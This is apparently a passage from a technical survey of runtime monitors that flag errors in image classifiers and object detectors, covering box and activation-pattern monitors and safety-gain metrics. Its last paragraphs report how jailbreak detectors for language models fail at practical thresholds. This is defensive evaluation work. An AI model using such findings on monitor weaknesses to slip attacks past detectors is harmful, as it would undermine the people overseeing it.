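They ran the classifier on each of the 25 sets and gave the whole set one label based on the classifier's accuracy. The car could drive normally if accuracy was above 70%, had to limit its speed if it was between 40% and 70%, and had to stop or hand over control if it was below 40%. A second network then learned to predict the label from a single image. This monitor works much like the traffic light that Bensalem and colleagues suggest for learned monitors.

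This monitor chose the right level for 92% of its test images. Since 15 of the 25 sets belonged to the "drive normally" level, a monitor that always chose that level would have scored 60%. Because the split was random, the same sign could appear in both training and test data with different amounts of haze, which probably made the test easier. Each label describes a whole set, so a clear image that the classifier gets wrong is still labelled "drive normally". The monitor therefore learns to recognise haze and blur rather than individual errors.

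Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, built a monitor whose rules people can read. It uses the weather, the type of road, the time of day and measures of image quality such as brightness and contrast. From 6,127 driving images and a record of where an object detector had missed something, their algorithm found ten typical sets of conditions. Each became a fuzzy rule, which applies to a greater or lesser degree instead of simply being true or false. The degree to which conditions o match a typical set p is

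μ(o) = 1 / (1 + ‖o − p‖²/σ²)

This is 1 for an exact match and ½ at distance σ. Eight rules predicted reliable detection and two predicted failures, one of them for a dark city street on a clear night.

Salvi and colleagues excluded those two sets of conditions from the ODD and tested the monitor on the images that remained. They counted a miss as hazardous if the object was in the car's path. These are their results per 1,000 images, with other monitors trained on the same data:

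| Monitor | Hazardous misses caught | Hazardous misses let through | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy rules | 0 | 5.0 | 32 |
| Decision tree | 1.1 | 3.8 | 396 |
| Neural network | 4.8 | 0.9 | 769 |
| Random | 1.5 | 2.3 | 431 |

They conclude that their monitor can improve safety without compromising availability. It does reduce availability only slightly, but it caught no hazardous misses, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would have been just as safe and had no false alarms. The test contained only about ten hazardous images, too few to rank the monitors with any confidence. For missed objects of any kind, 55% of the fuzzy monitor's alarms were correct, while about 41% of all images contained a miss. The monitor did somewhat better than chance, but it still failed to flag 397 misses per 1,000 images.

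Other failure predictors have done better. *ViLU* (2025) trained one on the errors of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and it detected errors better than plain confidence did on 13 sets of labelled images. But an earlier trained predictor did worse than plain confidence when the task changed from labels to captions. Training can also be unstable. Arunan J (2026), in *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, trained the same monitor from three random starting points and obtained AUROCs of 0.91, 0.50 and 0.96, where 0.50 is no better than guessing.

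### What each monitor needs

The table compares what developers need before they can use each method. Arunan J is the source for the overhead of dropout sampling, and Kalita and Singh is the source for the overhead of changed inputs.

| Monitor | Access to the network | Failures needed to build the score | Extra computing per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image properties | None | No | Very little |
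| Autoencoder | None | No | One run of a second network |
| Softmax or energy | Probabilities or logits | No | Almost none |
| Mahalanobis or kNN | Internal features | No | Little, but kNN must store training features |
| Ensemble | Several trained copies | No | One run per additional copy |
| Dropout sampling | Control of internal units | No | 10 to 50 runs |
| Changed inputs | Outputs only | No | 8 to 15 times the cost of softmax |
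| Failure predictor | Sometimes none | Yes | One run of the second model |

Even where the score needs no failures, developers need some to measure how many errors it misses.

### Where the scores stand on current benchmarks

Shin and Kim compared 20 scores on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They used 77 altered or unusually difficult versions of the test, including damaged photographs and artistic renditions. The table gives the average AUROC for detecting wrong answers from three widely used networks:

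| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Energy | 0.774 | 0.760 | 0.675 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| kNN | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |
| CANARY | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

The oldest and simplest score beats energy and both distances on all three networks. On ViT-B/16, the Mahalanobis distance is worse than guessing. *ShiftGuard* also found that feature distance ranked errors less well than confidence did, and that adding it to the confidence scores made those scores worse.

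CANARY, Shin and Kim's own method, combines softmax with distance more selectively. It first removes the main directions in which the features vary, because softmax already captures most of their information about the classes. It then measures the distance, in the remaining directions, to the 100th-nearest training image of the predicted class. Finally, it combines this distance with softmax, giving softmax 70% to 95% of the weight. Across five networks, CANARY matched or beat softmax in 382 of 385 test conditions on the study's main measure, but the improvement in AUROC is less than 0.01 on each network in the table. CANARY adds about 50 microseconds per image and, for ViT-B/16, 0.6 gigabytes of stored features.

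An AUROC of 0.85 still means many false alarms. If the scores of right and wrong answers followed two bell curves of equal width, a monitor with this AUROC would have to reject about 27% of right answers to catch 80% of errors, and about 57% to catch 95%.

Distance works better for detecting unfamiliar inputs, whether or not the network gets them wrong. *COMBOOD* (2026) reports that kNN ranked first among the scores for already trained networks in OpenOOD, a standard comparison for this task. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) lists OpenOOD results for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. kNN reaches 0.824 and softmax 0.778 on inputs very different from these photographs, such as handwritten digits, but the two are almost level on inputs that resemble them, at 0.802 and 0.803. *BootOOD* (2025) notes that scores of this kind often stop improving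 when the unfamiliar inputs are close in meaning to the known classes.

Some results look much better because developers fitted the score to examples of unfamiliar inputs. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, tested what happens when the unfamiliar inputs in operation come from a different source. On CIFAR-100, a score fitted to internal features reached an AUROC of 0.945 on new images from the dataset that had supplied its examples. When they fitted it on other datasets, it reached only 0.747, below the 0.808 of a distance-based score that used no such examples. The fitted score had mostly learned to recognise a particular dataset. On ImageNet, the same test lowered the AUROC from 0.989 to 0.917, still above the 0.891 of the score without examples. Adjusting a single constant on a separate validation dataset caused no such drop on either benchmark, but it brought almost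 no improvement.

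## Monitors that compare a network's internal activity with recorded patterns

A monitor can draw a boundary around the internal activity that the training images produced and raise an alarm whenever a new input's activity falls outside it. Distance scores instead measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training images. The boundary method comes from formal methods, the field that proves properties of programs, and needs no assumption about the distribution of the data. An alarm means exactly that the input's activity fell outside the boundary, which is a narrower meaning than users might expect.

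### Recording which neurons are on

The simplest way to record a network's activity is to store only whether each neuron, or internal unit, is on or off. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) built a monitor this way in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*. In many networks, a neuron passes on a positive value unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The monitor counts a neuron with a positive value as on (1) and any other as off (0), so a layer of 40 neurons gives each image a 40-digit pattern of ones and zeros.

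Developers build the monitor after training. They run the training images through the network again and keep the patterns from a layer near the output. Each class c has its own record, which contains only patterns from images that belong to c and that the network labelled correctly:

Z_c = { pattern(x) : x is a training image of class c, and f(x) = c }

When the network assigns the label c to a new image, the monitor compares the image's pattern with those in Z_c. It raises the alarm if the pattern differs from every recorded one in more than γ positions. The number of differing positions is called the Hamming distance. With γ = 0, only exact matches pass. If the only recorded pattern is 001, a monitor with γ = 1 also accepts 101, 011 and 000. In a layer of 40 neurons, a monitor with γ = 2 accepts 821 patterns for each recorded one, including the recorded pattern itself.

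Searching through thousands of stored patterns would be slow, so Cheng and colleagues store them as a binary decision diagram. This works like a flowchart with one yes-or-no question per neuron, so a check takes at most one step per neuron, however many patterns are stored. Such diagrams become impractical beyond about 200 neurons. In larger layers, the monitor can watch only the neurons that most affect the network's output, but it then accepts more patterns.

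They tested the monitor on handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and on German traffic signs. For the traffic signs, they monitored only the class "stop sign" and watched a quarter of the layer's 84 neurons. The table converts their published percentages into counts (the stop-sign percentages fit a test of 240 images):

| Test | γ | Alarms | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
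| 10,000 digits, 119 errors | 0 | 766 | 82 | 684 |
| 10,000 digits, 119 errors | 1 | 201 | 44 | 157 |
| 10,000 digits, 119 errors | 2 | 60 | 19 | 41 |
| 240 images, stop sign | 0 | 79 | 8 | 71 |
| 240 images, stop sign | 1 | 36 | 7 | 29 |
| 240 images, stop sign | 2 | 17 | 7 | 10 |
| 240 images, stop sign | 3 | 11 | 6 | 5 |

On the digits, the strictest monitor (γ = 0) raised 766 alarms and caught far more errors than the nine or so that as many random alarms would have caught. It reduced the error rate among the answers used from 1.19% to 0.40%, but raised about eight false alarms for each error it caught. Raising γ to 2 removed 94% of the false alarms but also 77% of the catches, leaving an error rate of 1.01%, hardly better than with no monitor. The trade-off was better for the stop-sign monitor, where γ = 3 removed 66 of 71 false alarms and lost only two of the eight caught errors. However,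 eight errors are too few to show that this would happen again.

Cheng and colleagues choose γ by raising it step by step on labelled images until an alarm is likely to coincide with an error. This rule favours a large γ. On the digits, raising γ increases the share of alarms that fall on errors from 11% to 32%, but the rule ignores the errors that no longer trigger alarms.

### Recording the range of each neuron

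On-off patterns discard how strongly each neuron responds. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) instead record the smallest and largest value of every neuron. Together these ranges form a box, which is a rectangle if the layer has two neurons.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and five correctly classified training images of cats give the values (1,1), (2,2), (2,3), (8,9) and (9,8). Both neurons are on in all five, so an on-off monitor would store the single pattern 11 and accept any image that turns both on. The box is more specific because it limits both neurons to values from 1 to 9, an area of 8 × 8 = 64. But most of that area is empty, and a new image with the values (5,5) would pass even though no training image produced similar values.

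The five points clearly form two groups, so the monitor can use two boxes. One covers the first three points, with a range of 1 to 2 for one neuron and 1 to 3 for the other, and has an area of 2. The other covers (8,9) and (9,8) and has an area of 1. The point (5,5) now lies outside both boxes and triggers an alarm. Unfortunately, so does (3,3), which is only one step away from (2,3). If the network is right about (3,3) and wrong about (5,5), the possible records compare as follows:

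| Record | Total area | (3,3) | (5,5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 64 | accepted | missed error |
| Two boxes | 3 | false alarm | error caught |
| Two boxes, every side moved out by 1 | 21 | accepted | error caught |
| Five boxes, one per point | 0 | false alarm | error caught |

The tightness of the record therefore sets the trade-off between missed errors and false alarms, as the threshold does for a score. Five boxes of zero size accept only exact repeats, so the monitor would almost always raise an alarm, while a single huge box would never raise one. Moving the sides out by 1 gives the correct result for both points, but the training images alone give no reason to choose that margin.

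Henzinger and colleagues use k-means, a standard grouping algorithm, to split each class into clusters. They add clusters until another one would improve the fit by less than a chosen fraction τ, so a smaller τ gives more and tighter boxes. If the monitor watches several layers, an input must fall inside a box in every layer. The monitor stores only two numbers per neuron for each box, however many training images the box covers.

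In the tests, each network learned some of a dataset's classes and then received images from all of them. A network that had learned only five digits, for example, also received the other five, which it could only misclassify. The datasets covered digits, clothing, small photographs and traffic signs. A threshold on softmax confidence did poorly when the network knew few classes, because the network tended to give unfamiliar images high confidence too. The boxes did better in those cases, and watching more layers mainly added correct alarms.

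Boxes were also faster in use. Checking 10,000 digits took 2 seconds with boxes in four layers and 17 seconds with on-off patterns in one layer. Building the boxes took longer, nearly three minutes, almost all of it for clustering, compared with 48 seconds for the patterns. The on-off monitor ran out of memory on a layer of 84 neurons. The tutorial *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) explains that Olber and colleagues later avoided this problem by storing the patterns as plain arrays that a graphics processor compares in parallel.

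When Henzinger and colleagues added the test images of the known classes to the record, the false alarms disappeared, because a box monitor cannot reject an image that helped to build its boxes. The monitor still detected almost as many unfamiliar images as before, so the boxes had mostly grown into space that the new classes did not occupy. In a test with five known digits, enlarging the boxes by 9% was also enough to remove every false alarm. Traffic signs were harder because each class had fewer than 1,000 training images. For these, the researchers used coarser clusters and enlarged the boxes by 10%.

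These tests mostly measure whether a monitor detects new classes. Ordinary mistakes can be harder to catch. For example, the runway detector's monitor of internal values, which was also a box monitor, missed 162 of the detector's 202 errors.

### What an alarm proves

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka claim a "sure guarantee" for their alarms, in contrast to the probable conclusions of statistical methods, and argue that it makes a monitor easier to certify. An alarm guarantees only that no image in the record for the predicted class produced this pattern or any pattern within γ of it. For a box monitor, the corresponding guarantee is that the activity lies outside every box for the predicted class. Both guarantees hold even if the images in operation are nothing like the training images.

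An alarm can satisfy the guarantee even when the network's answer is correct. This was true of 89% of the alarms on the digits with γ = 0. The pattern that triggers an alarm may even have occurred in training, because the record leaves out other classes and every training image that the network got wrong.

The absence of an alarm proves even less. At γ = 0, the monitor missed 37 errors on the digits. In each case, the watched neurons had exactly the same on-off pattern as for a training image that the network classified correctly. With a larger γ, or with boxes, the monitor also accepts activity that no training image produced.

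Henzinger and colleagues prove the stronger result that a monitor raises no false alarms once its record has "converged", meaning that no further image of a known class would enlarge it. Any image that such a monitor rejects does not belong to the predicted class. To confirm convergence, developers would need every possible image of the known classes. Convergence does not prevent missed errors, because an image of a dog can still produce values inside a box for cats.

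### Recording the network's mistakes as well

The training images that the network gets wrong contain useful information too. Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, build separate boxes from correct and incorrect decisions. Their monitor has three possible verdicts:

- **Accept**, if the input falls only inside a box of correct decisions.
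- **Uncertain**, if it falls inside boxes of both kinds.
- **Reject**, if it falls outside every box of correct decisions.

In the cat example, suppose the network also labelled two training images of dogs as cats, with the values (4,4) and (6,6). These form a box of incorrect decisions that ranges from 4 to 6 for both neurons. If the correct decisions have one large box, (5,5) falls inside both the correct and incorrect boxes, and the verdict is "uncertain". If they have two small boxes, (5,5) falls inside only the incorrect box, and the verdict is "reject".

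The monitor rejects everything outside the boxes of correct decisions, so the boxes of incorrect decisions only turn some acceptances into "uncertain" verdicts. If the system treats these verdicts as alarms, it will miss fewer errors but may also raise more false alarms.

Frequent "uncertain" verdicts can mean that the boxes are too large, which is the case if smaller boxes remove the overlap. If the overlap persists, the network produces similar internal values for right and wrong answers, and boxes in that layer cannot separate them well. Wu and colleagues warn that shrinking each box to a single point also removes the overlap but makes the record useless.

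To measure how tight a record is, they divide the single large box into a grid with as many divisions per side as there are training points, then count the cells that the smaller boxes touch. The five cats give a grid of 25 cells, and the two boxes touch three of them, so the coverage is 12%. This measure is the "resolution" in the paper's title. With many neurons, counting the overlaps between boxes exactly takes too much computation, so they compute upper and lower bounds, which differed by less than 0.1% in their tests.

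Wu and colleagues built 480 monitors for a digit classifier, one for each combination of ten digits, four layers and 12 values of τ. They tested them on 10,000 digits and 10,000 pictures of clothing. Loose boxes raised few false alarms but missed many of the unfamiliar images. Lowering τ tightened the boxes and caught more of these images, and correct acceptances fell only when τ was very small, in most cases below 0.1. Until then, safety improved with almost no loss of availability. For the digits 3, 5, 6 and 9, however, changing τ made no difference, so the researchers recommend a separate setting for each class. The best layer to monitor was the output layer for the digit classifier but usually the fourth from last for a clothing classifier, and they found no general rule for predicting it.

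An accurate network makes few mistakes, so there is little data for building the boxes of incorrect decisions. The digit classifier was right on 99.76% of its 60,000 training images, which leaves about 144 mistakes to divide among ten classes.

Bensalem and colleagues sketch a similar monitor that works like a traffic light. Each of its boxes also stores how many training samples it contains and whether the network classified them correctly. A box around two points is much weaker evidence than one around 2,000, and they propose using the number of samples to calculate an error bound for each box.

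The record can also grow during use. *Into the unknown*, by Kueffner, Lukina and colleagues, extends box monitoring to new classes that appear in operation. Wu and colleagues explain that this approach relies on people's help and on retraining the network.

### Making the record tolerate small changes

In *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng (2020) found that slight changes in lighting on a small laboratory race track could cause too many false alarms. Enlarging the record with more images did not solve the problem, so he calculated the effect of small changes instead.

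For each training image, the method finds the range of values that every watched neuron could take if each pixel changed by at most Δ. It passes ranges through the network layer by layer, much as Xiang's method does for the state of a moving system. The monitor then records the whole range. For example, if small changes to the image that produced (2,3) could raise the first neuron's value to 3.2, the box would extend to 3.2 and accept (3,3). In an on-off record, a neuron that could be either on or off matches both. Unlike a fixed enlargement, this margin depends on how the network responds to each image.

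An alarm from this monitor proves that every training image differs from the new image by more than Δ in at least one pixel. This guarantee covers the image itself and not only the network's internal activity, but it is modest, because two photographs of the same scene can easily differ that much.

The change cut false alarms from 0.62% of images to 0.125%. At ten images a second, that means one false alarm every 80 seconds instead of every 16. Cheng reports that the monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before, but gives no figures. Some of the other monitors he tried raised no false alarms, but they raised very few alarms of any kind.

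### Counting violations

A basic box monitor raises the alarm as soon as one neuron leaves its range, which is strict if the monitor checks hundreds of neurons. The tutorial by Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan describes a more tolerant hybrid that Hashemi and colleagues proposed in 2021. The hybrid replaces each neuron's minimum and maximum with its average plus or minus κ standard deviations, and raises the alarm only when more than a set number of neurons are out of range.

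Suppose each of 40 neurons stays in range 99.7% of the time, independently of the others. About 11% of normal inputs then have at least one neuron out of range, but only about one in 4,000 has more than two. Real neurons are not independent, so the actual figures will differ.

This monitor can reject some of its own training images, which an ordinary box monitor never does. The 99.7% figure assumes that κ is 3 and the values follow a bell curve. The tutorial recommends Chebyshev's inequality as a more cautious basis. It holds for any distribution, but guarantees only that at least 89% of values lie within three standard deviations of the mean.

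Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, turn the count into a score with an adjustable threshold:

s(x) = the smallest number of values out of range for any box of the predicted class

Their method uses both kinds of record. It groups training images by how much of each part of the network is active, then builds boxes from the network's internal values. If the network is unsure of the class, the method can average the scores for all classes, weighted by the network's probabilities. The table gives this version's average AUROC for telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones. SCALE, the strongest competitor on ImageNet, adjusts the network's internal values before computing a score.

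| Score | CIFAR-100, very different images | CIFAR-100, similar images | ImageNet, very different images | ImageNet, similar images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.778 | 0.803 | 0.852 | 0.760 |
| kNN | 0.824 | 0.802 | 0.902 | 0.711 |
| Box count | 0.887 | 0.800 | 0.951 | 0.786 |
| SCALE | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.965 | 0.814 |

The boxes clearly outperform kNN in three columns and match it in the fourth, and unlike kNN they don't store the features of individual training images. On CIFAR-100, they have no advantage over plain softmax when the unfamiliar images resemble the familiar ones. On two transformer networks, a newer design, they outperform every other score tested on such images, with AUROCs of 0.823 and 0.830.

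Recording more of the network did not always help. On CIFAR-100, recording two earlier layers as well as the last one before the output raised the AUROC for very different images from 0.835 to 0.880, but lowered it for similar images from 0.796 to 0.775. Yahiaoui and colleagues attribute this to the earlier layers, which respond to simple features such as edges and textures. Similar images share these features, so the extra ranges add noise.

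### Language models and object detectors

*LoRA-BAM* (2025) applies boxes to language models adapted to a particular subject by training a small set of added layers. The monitor records the values that the training questions produce in those layers and rejects a new question if its values fall outside every box. Its designers widen each side of a box in proportion to the spread of the values until 95% of familiar questions pass. They also adjust the method so that rewordings of familiar questions remain inside.

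Object detectors need a different arrangement because they return a list of objects instead of one label per image. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka suggest applying on-off patterns to detectors that divide the image into a grid and propose objects for each cell. *Monitoring Object Detection Abnormalities via Data-Label and Post-Algorithm Abstractions* (2021) describes a monitor that records the detector's expected output instead of its internal activity. The monitor divides the image into regions and uses labelled images to list the object sizes and positions that occur in each. A detection that does not match the list, such as a pedestrian in the sky, triggers an alarm.

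The monitor also checks consecutive images for consistency, much as model assertions do, and it too misses a pedestrian whom the detector never reports.

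## Measuring the safety gained and the availability lost

Developers have scored monitors with many metrics, including the share of alarms that coincide with errors and the AUROC. Few of these metrics show both the danger a monitor removes and the useful work it prevents. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, by Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, proposes three measures that together show both. Safety gain is the danger the monitor removes, residual hazard is the danger that remains, and availability cost is the useful work lost to alarms.

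### Two returns, three differences

The measures are based on the return used in reinforcement learning, which is the total reward that a system collects from a given moment onwards. Developers define two returns. The safety return S falls when something dangerous happens, for example by 1 for each collision. The mission return M rises when the system does its job, for example by 1 for each moment that a car keeps moving.

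Let S(f) be the safety return when the system follows the network f alone, S(f, m) the return with the monitor m in place, and S(f*) the return with an ideal network that is always right. M follows the same notation, and E stands for the average over all inputs the system meets. The measures are then

safety gain = E[ S(f, m) − S(f) ]

residual hazard = E[ S(f*) − S(f, m) ]

availability cost = E[ M(f) − M(f, m) ]

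Adding the first two lines cancels S(f, m):

safety gain + residual hazard = E[ S(f*) − S(f) ]

The right-hand side is the network's original hazard, which does not depend on the monitor. A monitor can therefore only remove some of this fixed total and leave the rest.

Each difference compares what happens with the monitor and without it, starting from the same moment. On a real road, only one of these outcomes occurs, but developers can run both in a simulator. Ferreira and colleagues describe driving tests in which Stocco and colleagues replayed the same scenarios with and without a monitor, then counted the failures it prevented and its unnecessary interventions. With recorded images, developers have to estimate the consequences of each answer.

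The simplest estimate ignores the future and looks at one image at a time. S is 0 if the network is wrong and the monitor stays silent, and 1 otherwise. M is 0 if the network is right and the monitor raises the alarm, and 1 otherwise. For n inputs, the formulas reduce to counting:

safety gain = errors caught / n

residual hazard = missed errors / n

availability cost = false alarms / n

This version assumes that all errors are equally dangerous, that the fallback is perfectly safe, and that rejecting a wrong answer loses no useful work.

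### The thousand inputs again

In the example at the start, the network got 50 of 1,000 inputs wrong, and its monitor caught 40 errors with 80 false alarms. The original hazard is 0.05, and the monitors score as follows:

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never-alarm | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 120 alarms at random (on average) | 0.006 | 0.044 | 0.114 |
| The example monitor | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
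| Perfect | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Always-alarm | 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 |

The always-alarm monitor has the same safety gain as the perfect one, so only the last column tells them apart.

Even the last column can be misleading when the network performs badly. When Dario and colleagues added heavy noise to their runway images, one monitor had a gain of 0.816, no residual hazard and a cost of only 0.184. The gain and the cost add up to 1, so the monitor had rejected every image. The cost was low because the network gave so few correct answers on the noisy images.

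The fixed sum also helps to check published results. Salvi and colleagues compared five monitors for the same object detector. For missed objects of any kind, gain and residual hazard should add up to the same number for all five, but the sums range from 0.396 for the random monitor to 0.475 for the neural network monitor. The five scores therefore can't all come from the same images counted in the same way, and small differences between them mean little.

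Developers can weight errors in the safety return by how much harm they do. In Guerin and colleagues' example of a car that reads road signs, mistaking "speed limit 30" for "speed limit 20" is much less serious than mistaking a stop sign for "speed limit 30".

Suppose 5 of the 50 errors are misread stop signs with a weight of 100, and the other 45 have a weight of 1. The original hazard is then 545 per 1,000 inputs. A monitor that catches 40 errors, including only one of the stop signs, has a gain of 139, about a quarter of the hazard. A monitor that catches 40 errors, including all five stop signs, has a gain of 535, or 98%. An unweighted count would give both monitors the same score, because each catches 80% of the errors.

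### Counting errors or altered images

The first of Guerin and colleagues' three experiments shows how much the results depend on what counts as dangerous. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and it labelled 79% of the test images correctly. They changed the brightness of the test images and compared two monitors. One checked for unusual values in the network's features, the other in the features of a separate autoencoder. They set both to reject 30% of the training images.

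They first counted the network's errors as the danger. Per 1,000 images, the results were:

| Monitor | Errors caught | Missed errors | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's features | 74 | 251 | 154 |
| Autoencoder's features | 184 | 140 | 304 |

The monitor built on the network's features did no better than chance, because 32% of its alarms fell on errors and the network was wrong on 32% of all images. The autoencoder did slightly better, at 38%, but it rejected nearly half of the images. Weak results like these were not unusual at the time. Ferreira, Arlat and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, tested three monitors on 79 datasets and found them no more accurate than a random monitor.

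Guerin and colleagues then counted every altered image as a danger, whether or not the network got it wrong. The autoencoder's residual hazard was now 0.156. If half of the test images were altered, it caught 344 altered images per 1,000 test images and raised only 144 false alarms. These were the same 488 alarms as before, but at least 160 of them were for images the network got right. Those would have been false alarms under the earlier definition and now counted as successes. The other monitor raised only 228 alarms, so it could not have caught more than 228 altered images.

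The autoencoder has the larger safety gain under both definitions, but whether its many extra alarms look like a large loss of availability or like good detection depends on the definition. Counting altered images assumes that the network is reliable on every normal image and that nobody should use it on an altered one. Neither assumption held here, because the network was wrong on 21% of the normal images and right on many of the altered ones.

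### Counting images or accidents

The second experiment tested a monitor on a simulated car in the driving simulator CARLA. The car drove along a city street until a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. It braked when its object detector detected a pedestrian in a danger zone ahead. The monitor checked for images with unusually low contrast, which can result from fog or blur, and for objects that appeared suddenly in front of the car. Any alarm stopped the car at once.

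Guerin and colleagues ran the scenario 53 times, for up to 220 time steps each, and damaged the camera images in twelve ways, including rain, smoke, sun flare and missing blocks of pixels. They scored the same monitor twice:

| What they counted | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors, image by image | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

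This monitor performed well on individual images, catching three quarters of the detector's errors and raising a false alarm on only 6.5% of images. Over 53 runs, however, it prevented only four of the eight accidents that happened without it, and the car lost 80% of its driving time. A monitor that stopped the car in the first frame would have prevented all eight accidents and increased the lost driving time to at most 100%.

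The lost availability rose so sharply because a stopped car stayed stopped until the end of the run. A false alarm in one frame made the car unavailable in all later frames too. Correct alarms also added to the loss in the second count, because the car stood still after them, but not in the first. About a quarter of all images triggered an alarm, correct or false.

The safety gain shrank because most detector errors don't cause accidents. Missing a pedestrian in one frame does little harm if the detector finds them in the next. In the driving system that Salvi and colleagues studied, a tracking program drops an object only after nine misses in a row. They calculated that five more misses would then lead to a crash with a stopped car ahead. In such a system, a monitor that catches only isolated misses would score well on individual images but prevent no crashes.

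The 80% figure depends on the rule that an alarm ends the run. A real car could drive on after a few seconds, which would reduce the loss of availability. The simulated car also stopped instantly, while a real one needs distance to brake, so the count of four prevented accidents may be optimistic. Guerin and colleagues tested a single scenario with deliberately damaged images, and their results do not predict how often such a car would crash or stop in traffic. But both counts used the same detector, monitor and images, so they differ only because they measure different things.

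Ferreira and colleagues cite a similar warning from Haq and colleagues, who tested driving networks on recorded images and in simulation. Several safety violations appeared only in the simulation.

### When rejecting an answer is dangerous

In the third experiment, a drone can no longer determine its position and has to land in a city. A network labels each part of a camera image as road, building, tree, low vegetation and so on, and the system proposes circular landing sites that seem to contain no roads or buildings. The monitor examines each site again at higher resolution and rejects it if it finds a forbidden area. If no site is left, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is.

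Availability does not matter during an emergency landing, because the drone has already abandoned its mission and only needs to avoid hurting anyone. Rejecting a good landing site can still cause harm, because the drone then opens its parachute and can drift onto a road. A monitor that always raised an alarm would open the parachute every time. Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2022), in *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing*, compared their landing system with this default and found the landing system much safer.

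Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues tested the monitor on 420 images, made from 70 aerial photographs and five kinds of damage. When they scored each proposed site separately, the safety gain was 0.805 and the residual hazard was 0.195. They then scored the place where the drone would land. A site scored 0 if it contained a road or building, and otherwise scored higher for a less hazardous surface. On this scale, the safety gain was only 0.108 and the residual hazard was 0.212.

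The fall from 0.805 to 0.108 overstates the difference, because the two scales have different totals. The first pair of numbers adds up to 1, so 0.805 means that the monitor removed 80.5% of the hazard. The second pair adds up to 0.32, and 0.108 is 34% of that. The monitor still looks less than half as effective on the second scale because that scale, unlike the first, includes the harm false alarms do when no other safe site is available.

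The safety gain for a single image can be negative. If the network has found a meadow and the monitor rejects it, the drone may come down on a road it would otherwise have avoided. The gain cannot be negative in the simple counting version, where an alarm is always assigned the full safety return.

### What the usual scores take for granted

Most studies of monitors use standard scores for yes-or-no decisions instead of these three measures. Several of those scores are the same counts divided by different totals. Dividing the safety gain by the network's error rate gives recall, the share of errors caught. Dividing the availability cost by the network's accuracy gives the false-positive rate, the share of right answers rejected.

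Other scores combine missed errors and false alarms into one number, and each combination implies a judgement about their relative cost. The table applies four common scores to the 1,000 inputs:

| Score | Example monitor | Never-alarm | Always-alarm | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (share of correct verdicts) | 91% | 95% | 5% | A false alarm is as bad as a missed error |
| Recall (share of errors caught) | 80% | 0% | 100% | False alarms cost nothing |
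| Precision (share of alarms on errors) | 33% | undefined | 5% | Missed errors cost nothing |
| F1 (combines precision and recall) | 0.47 | 0 | 0.10 | A false alarm is as bad as a missed error, and accepting right answers earns nothing |

The never-alarm monitor scores higher on accuracy than the useful one, and the always-alarm monitor scores highest on recall. F1 avoids both extremes, but it weights missed alarms and false alarms equally, and few designers of a braking system would agree that overlooking a pedestrian is exactly as bad as braking unnecessarily.

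The AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, avoids this judgement because it doesn't depend on choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of errors caught against the share of right answers rejected, for every possible threshold. It runs from the never-alarm monitor, where both shares are 0, to the always-alarm monitor, where both are 1. But a real system runs at one threshold, so most of the curve describes monitors that nobody would use.

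Two monitors with the same AUROC can therefore behave very differently. Suppose monitor A scores 25 of the 50 errors higher than any right answer, and the other 25 no differently from right answers. Monitor B scores all 50 errors higher than the lower-scoring half of the right answers, but no differently from the higher-scoring half. Both have an AUROC of 0.75.

| False alarms allowed | Availability cost | Errors caught by A | Errors caught by B |
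|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.010 | about 25 | about 1 |
| 475 | 0.475 | about 38 | 50 |

For a car that can tolerate very few false alarms, A removes half of the hazard and B removes almost none. If a person can check half of all answers, B is better because it misses nothing. The AUROC cannot show which monitor suits a given system.

This also happens with real monitors. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a language model produce content it would normally refuse. The detectors read the model's internal values, and the tests covered four language models and twelve families of attack. In some cases, a detector had a high AUROC for a family but caught few of its prompts at a threshold strict enough for everyday use.

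They also found that a threshold may not produce the false-alarm rate it was set for. They set one detector to reject 5% of harmless prompts from a curated collection, but it rejected between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the language model. With Llama 2, the detector caught 96.5% of attacks on average, at a false-alarm rate of 23.6%. Reporting that detection rate alongside the intended 5% false-alarm rate would make the monitor look far better than it was.

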